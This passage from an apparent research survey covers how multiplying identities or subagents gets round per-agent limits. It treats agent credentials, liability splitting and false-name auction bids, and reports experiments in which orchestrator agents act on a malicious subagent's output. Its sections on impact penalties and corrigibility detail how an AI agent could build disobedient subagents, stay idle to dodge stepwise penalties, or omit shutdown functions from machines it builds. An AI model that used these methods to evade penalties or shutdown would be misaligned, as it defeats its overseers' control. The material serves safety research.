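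The method that hides the name could also solve this. The ministry gives each body that uses its service a different reference number for the same person. If the center likewise gave each shop its own number for each person, the shop could count all of that person's agents together without learning a name. The shop would learn which agents belong to the same person, which the present design conceals, and several shops could learn more by comparing records of agents they had all dealt with. That loss of privacy seems reasonable for enforcing limits on scarce goods.

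*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent on the web inherit the access of the person it represents, "no more, no less". A newspaper subscriber's agent could read what the subscriber can. An anonymous user's agent would get free access at a limited rate, like an anonymous human visitor. Each request would carry labels for the agent's software, the kind of user it represents and its purpose, with a signature to make impersonation harder.

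Bandara and colleagues define the unit of access as the human and the agent together. Taken literally, this would give a subscriber with ten agents ten units. The newspaper can avoid that by counting all ten agents against the same subscription, which is closer to the principle. It can't do this for anonymous users, who have no subscription.

| Scheme | Does a new agent bring a new allowance? |
|---|---|
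| A-corp, new agent inside it | No, if services count by A-corp. The agents share its assets. |
| A-corp, new A-corp with the same owner | Yes, unless services add up what one owner's A-corps do. |
| China, newly registered agent | Yes, if services count by agent. They can't see the common owner. |
| China, subagent using its parent's key | No, but nobody can tell from the key which of them acted. |
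| Web proposal, subscriber's agent | No, if the service counts by subscription. |
| Web proposal, anonymous agent | Yes. It looks like a new visitor. |

Whether a service limits requests by agent or by person matters a great deal once somebody has paid for a false identity. If a stand-in charges $200 for one face scan and then registers 1,000 agents, each with its own 1,000 requests, the scan adds only 0.02 cents to the cost of each request. It adds 20 cents if the service counts by person, because all the agents then share a single limit of 1,000 requests.

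Even if an agent inherits a person's access, the service still has to decide how large the agent's allowance should be. Platforms told Pattison, Boulos and colleagues that an agent answering one question may produce twenty times as much traffic as a human (*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, 2026). A limit that a person would never notice could stop their agent after a few questions. If the service raises everyone's limit twentyfold to accommodate agents, each false identity also becomes twenty times as useful.

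### A company with nothing to lose

Liability depends on the harm, not on how many agents caused it, so a firm gains nothing by using fifty agents instead of one. But a court has to order somebody to pay, and a company can't pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company's agents have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, and a precaution that costs $30,000 a year would halve the chance. The precaution prevents $50,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth having, but whether the company pays for it depends on how much the company owns.

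| Company's assets | Expected liability without precaution | With precaution | Saving | Worth $30,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | yes |
| $6 million | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | just |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | no |
| none | $0 | $0 | $0 | no |

The owner of the $10 million company can move into the third row by splitting it into ten companies, each with $1 million and a tenth of the agents. The combined chance of an accident is still about 1 percent a year, but the victim can now collect only $1 million, so the owner's expected liability falls from $100,000 to $10,000 a year. Even if each of the nine extra companies cost $9,000 a year to run, the owner would still save money. Here the new identities reduce what the owner can lose, rather than adding to an allowance.

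Taxi owners were dividing their fleets among small companies to limit liability long before AI agents existed. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a cab ran over a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000 per cab. One of its shareholders, Carlton, had an interest in ten such companies. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone didn't make Carlton personally liable.

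A-corps would limit their owners' liability in the same way, at least at first. Arbel and colleagues rely on courts to make the owners pay ("pierce the veil") if an A-corp has too little capital, its owners mix its money with their own, or it conceals a fraud. They want judges to be stricter with A-corps than with other companies because new A-corps are so easy to create. The taxi case suggests that judges may need a statute that supports this stricter approach.

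One such statute could set a minimum capital. In the example, the company would pay for the precaution only if the minimum were at least $6 million. That would discourage splitting, since ten companies would need $60 million. But most small firms couldn't afford the minimum. If tying up money costs 5 percent a year, holding $6 million costs $300,000 a year, which is three times the damage the agents are expected to do.

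Compulsory insurance is cheaper, because one insurer's reserves can cover thousands of companies that won't all have accidents in the same year. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost $100,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it. Even a company with no assets would save money by spending the $30,000 on the precaution. Splitting into ten companies wouldn't lower the total premium, because each would have a tenth of the risk and pay a tenth of the premium.

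That result depends on each policy covering the whole $10 million. A legal minimum of $1 million per company would bring back the taxi problem. The insurer must also be able to check whether the company is taking the precaution. It needs to know who the owner is too, because an owner with a history of accidents could otherwise start a new company with a clean record. Probably no insurer would offer full cover for the very largest harms.

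The law could instead make owners pay whatever their companies can't. The same owner would then be liable for all ten companies' unpaid debts, and founding an eleventh wouldn't reduce that liability. Arbel and colleagues would use this rule only as a fallback. They want limited liability to attract people to the new form, and they argue that punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm deters nobody. The second reason seems too strong, because an owner who can't supervise each action still decides how many agents to run, what to let them do and how much insurance to buy.

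Owner liability fails if the registered owner is a stand-in with no money, and insurance doesn't cover damages above the policy's limit. Using both would probably work better than either alone, with the insurer paying first and the owner liable for the rest. Both still depend on a register that names the real owner.

### When agents trust the label

A court can use a credential to identify whom to pursue, but other agents can read it too, and it may affect which agents they trust. Mao, Qian and colleagues published experiments on this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026). In each task, an orchestrator, an agent that delegates work, could call on four subagents. One had a harmful or reckless goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The orchestrator couldn't change any files itself, so only a subagent it had authorised could do damage.

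The orchestrator usually saw a label for each subagent, such as its model's name or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. With truthful family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, the figure rose to 74.6 percent.

The natural remedy is to prove that labels are genuine, which the researchers call attestation. They tested it with one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, in three harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents. They also tried hiding the labels and forcing a check before any change to the files. The table shows their score for the harm remaining at the end, where a higher score means more harm.

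| Harness | No defence | Labels attested | Labels hidden | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Attestation increased harm in every harness. Mao and colleagues think this happened because the proof made the labels more persuasive. A genuine label shows which model a subagent runs on, but the danger here came from the subagent's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same limit in credentials, which can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do.

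The evidence is weaker than three increases out of three would suggest. The increase in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points, all three results come from one orchestrator model, and hiding the labels also increased harm in two of the harnesses. Attestation did improve some other scores. In Pi, for example, the score for overlooking or spreading risks fell from 23.1 to 15.1. So the experiments don't show that registering agents makes them more dangerous in general, but they do suggest that the agent choosing the helpers shouldn't see the credential. Separate software could check the credential, record it for later and set each helper's permissions according to the task.

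The wider experiments, with eight orchestrator models, also cast some doubt on whether agents will guard an A-corp's keys. When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72 percent of cases on average. These orchestrators were far less careful than the managers Arbel and colleagues expect, though this isn't a direct test because they had no assets of their own to lose.

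### Forgery, privacy and exclusion

Any program can put a false name in a web request. A signature stops the simplest forgeries, because the forger doesn't have the key. Bandara and colleagues propose a public registry of the keys that agent operators use. Agents can still be copied together with their keys, and Otsuka and colleagues note that without a link to particular hardware, nothing ensures that only one instance is using an identity. Copying does little harm to a quota, since all the copies draw on the same allowance. It matters more for liability, because the owner of a stolen key may be held responsible for what the thief does with it. Permissions that expire quickly and a registry that can cancel a key at once reduce the damage, but they don't undo what the thief has already signed.

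Checking signatures can't expose a stand-in, because the stand-in's credential is genuine. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people, like those that earlier real-name systems produced. A stand-in takes a risk and will want payment for it, which raises the cost of an identity, but someone with no money and little fear of the police may ask for very little. A cap on how many agents one person can register would at least force the buyer to find more stand-ins.

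Privacy is the most serious objection, since a credential that an agent shows everywhere leaves a record of its owner's shopping, reading and medical questions. The proposals are all meant to let an agent prove what it needs to without revealing more about its owner. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a payment card, which a shop can accept without learning everything the bank knows about the customer. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, but where a person could have browsed anonymously, the agent would only have to prove that somebody authorised it.

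China's system keeps names from businesses, and a leak from either government body alone wouldn't connect an agent to a name. It gives little protection against the state, which can order both bodies to hand over their halves of the records. No technical barrier stops an improper order, no overseer can currently combine the two sets of records to check for abuse, and the system doesn't notify the person being traced. He and colleagues conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts really constrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. The secrecy also means that victims can't find out who harmed them unless an authority agrees to trace the agent.

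Some people can't get a credential, and so can't register an agent, because the ministry's face scan rejects them. Face recognition fails more often for some demographic groups. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that now comes from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, so exclusion could be a serious loss. A second way to prove identity, such as an appointment at a government office, would help people the scan rejects.

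Asking for credentials less often would also help. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their mandate that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, a service could give each anonymous agent a small allowance and accept that some users will collect several. An agent could then look up train times anonymously but would need credentials to open a bank account.

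## Impact penalties and agents that build agents

Credentials, capital requirements and insurance act on an AI agent from outside. A designer can also try to limit an agent's effects by writing the limit into the objective it maximises. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot moving a box across a room. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase on the way. Nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't break, so the paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact.

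An impact penalty is meant to limit effects. But the leading proposals measure what one particular agent can do, which ties them to that agent's identity. If the agent can build a second agent, it may be able to have a large effect while incurring little or no penalty.

### Task reward minus distance from a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general formula. At each step, the agent receives

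*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures the distance between the two states, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. A weighted penalty is more flexible than a ban because it allows side effects when the reward is large enough. If breaking something counts as a distance of 1 and *β* is 0.5, it is worthwhile to break eggs for an omelette worth 10, but not to walk through a vase to save time worth 0.1.

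The designer has to choose a baseline. The agent's starting state works badly where other things are changing, though it seems a natural choice. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt first.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt and break. Without the agent, the vase would be in pieces, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this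 offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. Each action counts only once, when the agent takes it. Some harm takes longer than one step to appear, though. A vase that the agent places on the belt is still intact a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare two predicted futures, called inaction rollouts, one after the action and one after inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both.

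### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest distance is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss of access to all *N* possible states:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

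*R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent could get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states. If we ignore the time the agent needs, it can reach all eight while every vase is intact. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are ways of scoring the world other than the agent's task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to score on the *i*-th of these if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that reward. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing (∅):

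Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The designer divides this penalty by a scaling term, multiplies by a weight and subtracts the result from the task reward. An agent that remains able to pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square, and found that five randomly drawn auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour.

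Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than if it had let people switch it off.

Even so, a comparison that looks only one step ahead can miss most of the gain. In their example, the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 250 points. The agent can disable the off-switch at either of its first two steps. If it does nothing at the first, it can still disable the switch at the second, so inaction is worth 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1 point, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. The simplest version of their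 agent failed the off-switch test for this reason, and they recommend comparing longer predicted futures.

### The blue button and the red button

Both measures depend on what this particular agent could reach or achieve. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls such measures indexical, a term linguists use for words like "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. His earlier proposal, "twenty billion questions", is non-indexical because it compares the expected values of a huge number of variables with their values in the baseline state, regardless of who changed them.

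Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses a gridworld to show why this matters. An agent, A, stands next to three parts that it can assemble into a second robot, the subagent. A blue button to the east gives A its task reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point the first time any robot steps on a red button, and A is penalized for becoming better able to get that point. To give the red button some meaning, Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot might escape into the real world if it spent too long there.

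Suppose each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. A starts eight turns from the red button, so it could get 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, of the auxiliary reward. This figure would stay the same if A did nothing from the start, so 0.66 is the inaction baseline. For now, the penalty applies only to increases above it.

A short corridor leads past the red button to the blue one. From the square beside the red button, A could press it in one turn, so its attainable reward there is 0.95, which is 0.29 above the baseline. With a penalty weight of 3, A's penalty for that one square is 0.86, more than the reward for completing its task. A long, winding corridor stays at least eight squares from the red button and incurs no penalty. Suppose building the subagent takes five turns.

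| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Task reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the short corridor | about 9 | 0.63 | at least 0.86 |
| A takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.24 | none |
| A builds a subagent, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.49 | none |

The subagent can take the short corridor because the formula still refers to A. When the subagent is beside the red button, it could press the button in one turn, but A is still eight turns away. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. In another version of the gridworld, the winding corridor also brings A too close to the red button, so using the subagent to press the blue button incurs a lower penalty than any other way of pressing it.

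A designer might try to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but would then have to define in advance what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that A could build a machine that only goes straight ahead, or roll a boulder down the corridor. A boulder can't choose to turn south, so it makes little sense to calculate what it could achieve by doing so.

### Giving up control

A also has to give up some control. If the subagent obeys A's orders, then when it is beside the red button, A could shout "go south!" and have the button pressed within one turn. A's attainable reward would then be 0.95, and A would incur the same penalty as if it stood there itself. An obedient subagent is in effect part of A, much as the Entity List's restrictions reach an unlisted company that acts for a listed one. To avoid the penalty, A has to build a subagent that will ignore A's orders, at least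 in situations like this one.

The subagent still can't do everything. If it were on its way to press the red button, A could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, which would raise A's attainable reward towards 1 and increase the penalty. A therefore has to build a subagent that won't press the button. Armstrong describes this as a restriction on having the power to do something turning into a restriction on doing it.

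That is a much weaker safeguard. In an earlier version of the example, the designers don't want A to gain the ability to teleport, since it could then reach the red button at any moment. The subagent is allowed to learn to teleport as long as it never uses this ability to press the red button. Designers adopt attainable utility preservation to stop an agent before it gains dangerous abilities, and the subagent removes most of that protection.

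### Why the baseline matters too

Under the stepwise baseline, even pressing the red button becomes possible. This baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed if A had done nothing at the last step. If A did nothing, the two states are the same and the penalty is zero, whatever the subagent has been doing. So once the subagent is running, A can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing.

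The penalty could still apply while A is building the subagent. In Armstrong's solution, A programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns. During construction and at launch, A's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, and the dormant subagent can neither help nor get in the way. A's attainable reward doesn't change, so A incurs no penalty. After two turns, the subagent can act freely.

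A non-indexical penalty fails in the same way, as Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains. The "twenty billion questions" penalty would register a change in any of its variables, but under the stepwise baseline it compares two identical states whenever A does nothing. The variables no longer refer to A, but the baseline still does, because it depends on A's last action. To limit effects, a designer has to remove the agent's identity from both the variables and the baseline.

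Armstrong's summary table gives his findings on whether a subagent neutralises each kind of penalty.

| Penalty | Stepwise baseline (nothing at the last step) | Inaction baseline (nothing from the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | yes | no |
| Indexical, on losing ability | yes | no |
| Indexical, on gaining ability | yes | mostly |

Under the inaction baseline, twenty billion questions and relative reachability still work, although neither stops A from building a subagent. Attainable utility preservation mostly fails if A can build the subagent without a large penalty, which Armstrong thinks is probable.

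Losses and gains differ because A and the subagent together can always achieve at least as much as A can alone. A penalty that keeps A's ability above some minimum therefore keeps the pair's ability above it too, but a penalty that keeps A's ability below some maximum doesn't limit the pair. Armstrong illustrates the case of a minimum with a subagent that has no legs, so that A would have to give up its own. In this version, A starts 15 turns from the red button, with an attainable reward of 0.46. If A gives its legs to an independent subagent, its attainable reward falls to zero and it is penalized for the loss. A can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, because it could still order the subagent to the red button.

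Attainable utility preservation penalises both increases and decreases in A's ability, which makes A's job harder but not impossible. The subagent has to keep A's ability at the baseline level without using it. Armstrong compares this to someone who must carry little cash but always be able to get more, and who can manage this by spending the cash and carrying a bank card. In the extreme case, the subagent shuts A in a box and promises to obey certain orders, which A will never give.

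### Objections from the authors of the measures

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability paper, replied in the comments that building a subagent can itself be penalized. With inaction rollouts, the agent compares a predicted future in which it has built the subagent with one in which it hasn't, so the penalty includes the subagent's effects on the auxiliary rewards. The agent avoids this penalty only if the subagent affects none of those rewards. A designer could therefore include a reward that any subagent would trigger, such as one for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was built.

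Armstrong answered that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which is an unsolved problem that he thought was probably unsolvable. He also argued that the penalty for building a subagent has to be higher than the penalty for the agent's other ways of doing its task, and that a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary rewards might keep that penalty very low.

Krakovna seems right on the first point. Her reward only has to distinguish the original state from all others, so it doesn't need to identify subagents. But for the same reason, it would penalise a robot roughly equally for moving a chair and for building a subagent, which makes Armstrong's second point more important. Designers want the agent to do something, so they have to set the penalty's weight low enough for ordinary work to be worthwhile. If building a subagent is penalised no more than ordinary work, that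 weight won't prevent it.

Krakovna gives a reason why building another agent might incur a smaller penalty than acting directly. An agent driving along a winding road must keep turning the wheel to avoid a crash. Each turn makes a large difference compared with inaction, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts repeatedly penalises the agent for driving safely. If the penalty for each correction is 1 point, a hundred bends add up to 100 points. An agent that instead built a driver for a single penalty of 20 points would avoid 80 points. Krakovna regards the repeated penalties as a general fault of inaction rollouts that researchers need to fix.

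The rollouts do restore some protection. Armstrong accepts that if the agent does nothing throughout the predicted futures, the stepwise baseline works like an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent then can't press the red button, but it can still learn to teleport.

Another commenter thought the underlying problem was that the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people. If the designer changed the formula to count a subagent's abilities, the agent might have a reason to stop the people around it from becoming too capable. The commenter expected a robust measure to need details of the environment and some notion of responsibility, like the one people use to decide whether parents should pay for a vase their child has broken.

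Alexander Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring". The first claim counts against Armstrong's argument only if the agents in those environments could build other agents. In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, the agent could only move in four directions or stay put. But Armstrong's argument assumes an agent that plans perfectly and understands its world, so it proves that the loophole exists without showing that a trained agent would find it.

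Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* had already dealt with a related problem. An agent that is penalized for everything people do in response to it may have a reason to stop them from doing anything. But if the penalty leaves out people's responses entirely, the agent can have its effects through people by manipulating them. For example, it could talk someone into pressing a button, and that person, like Armstrong's disobedient robot, would not be part of the agent.

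### Loopholes without a subagent

The agent may not need a helper. An indexical penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In the gridworld, A could lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking, then go straight down the short corridor without ever being able to turn towards the red button. This would avoid a penalty on gains but incur one on losses, because A's attainable reward would drop from 0.66 to zero.

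*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, likewise treats the subagent as a symptom of a more general problem. It agrees with Armstrong that a subagent helps an agent get around a limit on gaining ability but not a limit on losing it, and that the subagent must be outside the agent's control when it begins to act.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the agent's own attainable rewards with scores from outside overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. An overseer can give a bad score to starting an agent that ignores orders, even if doing so leaves the first agent's abilities unchanged, so this penalty need not be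 indexical.

Their method also sets the weight *λ* automatically. After each step, it changes *λ* by *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *ℓ* is the observed loss, *α* is the rate of losses the operator will accept and *η* is a step size. With *α* at 5 percent and *η* at 1, a full loss raises the weight by 0.95 and a safe step lowers it by 0.05. One loss therefore cancels out nineteen safe steps, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in twenty. Overman and Bayati tested this on text-based games and on programming tasks where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. Violation rates came close to the targets.

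The mathematical guarantee assumes that an agent stops causing losses once it is cautious enough. At a high enough penalty weight, the agent always takes the baseline action, which is fine if that action is harmless. But if an independent subagent is already running, the losses can continue even if the first agent does nothing at every step, and raising the weight won't help. The method could still work if the overseers recognised the danger before the agent built the subagent.

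### Passing on the off-switch

An off-switch raises the same difficulty as an impact penalty, because switching off one agent needn't stop the agents it has built. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what an agent's objective would have to do for a shutdown button to work. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. If nobody presses it, the agent should pursue its normal goal. It should also create only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands too.

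Utility indifference, a technique based on Armstrong's work, fails this last requirement. The agent has one objective for normal operation and another for shutdown. If someone presses the shutdown button, an adjustment to the agent's utility makes the two cases equally good in expectation, so the agent has nothing to gain by resisting.

Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that adding a shutdown function lowers normal performance by 1 point, and that failing to stop the machines after the shutdown button is pressed loses 1,000 points under the shutdown objective.

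| | With shutdown function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Somebody presses it, before compensation | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | +99 | +1,100 |
| Somebody presses it, after compensation | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the shutdown function out of the machines it builds. The compensation that removes its reason to resist shutdown also offsets any loss from building machines that won't stop. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would accept any loss under the shutdown objective in exchange for any gain in normal performance, however small. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but an agent using it acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

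Soares and colleagues doubt that penalizing an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons is a good approach, because the agent would still have a reason to look for something that does the job but falls outside the penalty's definition, such as Armstrong's boulder. Requiring the agent to preserve shutdown no matter what would create a different problem, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

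Koen Holtman is more optimistic about penalties for losing abilities. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman expects that an agent with limited resources in an uncertain world would build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, because it has to stay flexible. This fits Armstrong's finding that a penalty on losing ability still works after the agent builds a subagent. But such a subagent is useful to people only if its maker is willing to stop it. Holtman's earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) addresses that willingness with simulations in toy universes and a proof for a broader range of them.

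Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. Any agent it starts receives the same five. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these objectives with only small errors, the probability of a safety violation over a fixed number of steps stays below a calculable bound.

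In this design, the operation that creates subagents copies the agent's objectives to them, so the agent doesn't have to aim to make them safe. This copying makes the proof possible, but the proof covers only agents created through that operation. If an agent wrote a program and persuaded somebody to run it elsewhere, the program might not inherit any of the objectives.

Nayebi also proves that checking new agents afterwards can't always work, since no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the safety conditions. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that violates the conditions if and only if the program finishes running. A procedure that could judge every agent could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent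 that violated the conditions only after those steps would pass.

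## Auctions, reputation systems and privacy budgets under false identities

Armstrong's subagent gets around an impact penalty because the formula measures one agent and not its helper. People who can invent names find similar gaps in rules that apply to each person separately. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of false names in auctions, voting, matching, file sharing and many other settings. For auctions, reputation systems and databases of personal information, researchers have worked out how to remove the advantage of using several identities, and what drawbacks this has. An auction loses some efficiency, a community becomes less open to newcomers, and people who query a database have to share a limited supply of answers.

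### Bidding under two names

In a second-price auction for a single painting, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10 and 7, the winner pays 7. Your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay, so you do best by bidding what the painting is worth to you. Bidding under a second name doesn't help, because the extra bid can only raise your price or win you the painting for more than it is worth to you. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) cites a proof by Pan and colleagues that this is essentially the only one-item auction that always sells the item, treats bidders alike, makes honest bidding the best strategy and gives bidders no reason to use extra names.

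The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the idea to several goods. Bidders state a value for each good and each combination. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner for the loss they cause the others:

payment = (best total the others could have had without this bidder) − (total the others get with this bidder)

If each bidder has only one name, honest bidding is again the best strategy. Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 6 and both at 12, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 8. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 8, the value the rival loses by not getting the pair.

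Now suppose the bidder enters under two names, each bidding 6 for one good. If the first name were absent, the highest total value the others could get would still be 8, with the rival taking the pair. When the first name takes part, the others get 6, the value of the second name's good. The first name therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2, and so does the second, for a total of 4. The auctioneer treats each name's gain as a benefit to somebody else, which lowers the other name's price.

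Exaggerating the bids lowers the price further. If each name bids 8, each pays 8 − 8 = 0, so the bidder gets both goods free. Somebody who valued the pair at only 6 could do the same and take the goods from a rival who valued them at 8. This is risky if other bidders may turn up, since the exaggerated bids could then win at prices above what the goods are worth to the bidder.

### What a safe auction gives up

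An auction is false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is at least as good as any other strategy, including bidding under several names. It is efficient if it allocates the goods so that their total value to the bidders is highest. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of goods can always be efficient. Their proof uses the numbers above.

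Assume that such an auction exists.

1. Two different people each want one good, at 6, and the rival wants the pair at 8. Efficiency gives the two people the goods, since 12 is more than 8. Either could have bid just over 2 and still won, and nobody has to pay more than they bid. So neither can pay more than about 2, or they would do better to understate their value.
2. One person values each good at 6. This person can't pay more than about 4 for both, or they would do better to pose as the two people in the first case.
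3. One person values each good at 3. Efficiency gives the pair to the rival, since 8 is more than 6. But by claiming to value each good at 6, this person gets both for about 4 and gains 2. Honest bidding isn't the best strategy, which contradicts the assumption.

The problem arises because the rival wants both goods or neither. If the rival instead valued each good at 4 separately, the first bidder would pay 8 under one name and 4 + 4 under two. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is false-name-proof if all bidders treat the goods as substitutes, so that a higher price for one good never makes anybody want less of another. An auction of identical units satisfies this if each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that, whatever a bidder's own preferences, splitting can't help if an extra good adds less to the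 other bidders' combined value the more goods they already have. An auctioneer may not know in advance whether this holds, because it depends on what the bidders want.

A simple, safe alternative is to sell everything as one bundle at the second-highest bid. But if two people each want a different good and value it at 6, neither can outbid the rival who offers 8 for the bundle, and a third of the possible value is lost. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara had already designed a false-name-proof auction in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000). It did better than the single bundle in simulations, but it doesn't guarantee efficiency either.

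The possible loss grows with the number of goods. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of *m* goods can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value. That limit is two-thirds for two goods and one-fifth for nine. These are worst cases, and VCG may still do well in practice even though people can split their bids. Splitting can also hurt the bidder, because someone who needs two goods together and bids for them under separate names may win only one, which is useless alone.

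### Tying bids to money

Recent work avoids part of this problem by limiting something that a false name can't duplicate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the adaptive clinching auction, which sells a divisible good to bidders with fixed budgets, in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*. The price rises gradually, and a bidder secures ("clinches") some of the good whenever the other bidders can no longer buy everything that is left. Suppose 100 units remain, and another bidder drops out at a price of $2, so your competitors can buy only 80. You get 20 units at $2, and the auction continues.

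Zhang and colleagues prove that a bidder can't gain by splitting into any finite number of names, whatever values those names report, as long as their declared budgets total no more than the bidder's real budget. The auctioneer can enforce this by requiring the money in advance. Someone with $100 can enter as one bidder with $100 or ten with $10 each, much as a parent agent divides its budget among subagents. In the two-name VCG example, by contrast, the bidder could invent values freely.

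The result doesn't remove the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues also design a version for blockchain exchanges, where traders can both buy and sell, but it achieves only a weaker form of efficiency. Earlier work had shown that full efficiency is impossible in such a market even when nobody can overstate a budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that if traders can overstate their budgets, even the weaker form is impossible.

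A large market doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, shows for one type of exchange that honesty remains the best strategy in the limit only if each trader's share of the identities shrinks towards zero. A trader who goes from 10 identities out of 1,000 to 1,000 out of 100,000 still has a 1% share, so market growth doesn't help if the trader adds identities at the same rate. Nag also derives a cost per identity that would make splitting into several identities unprofitable.

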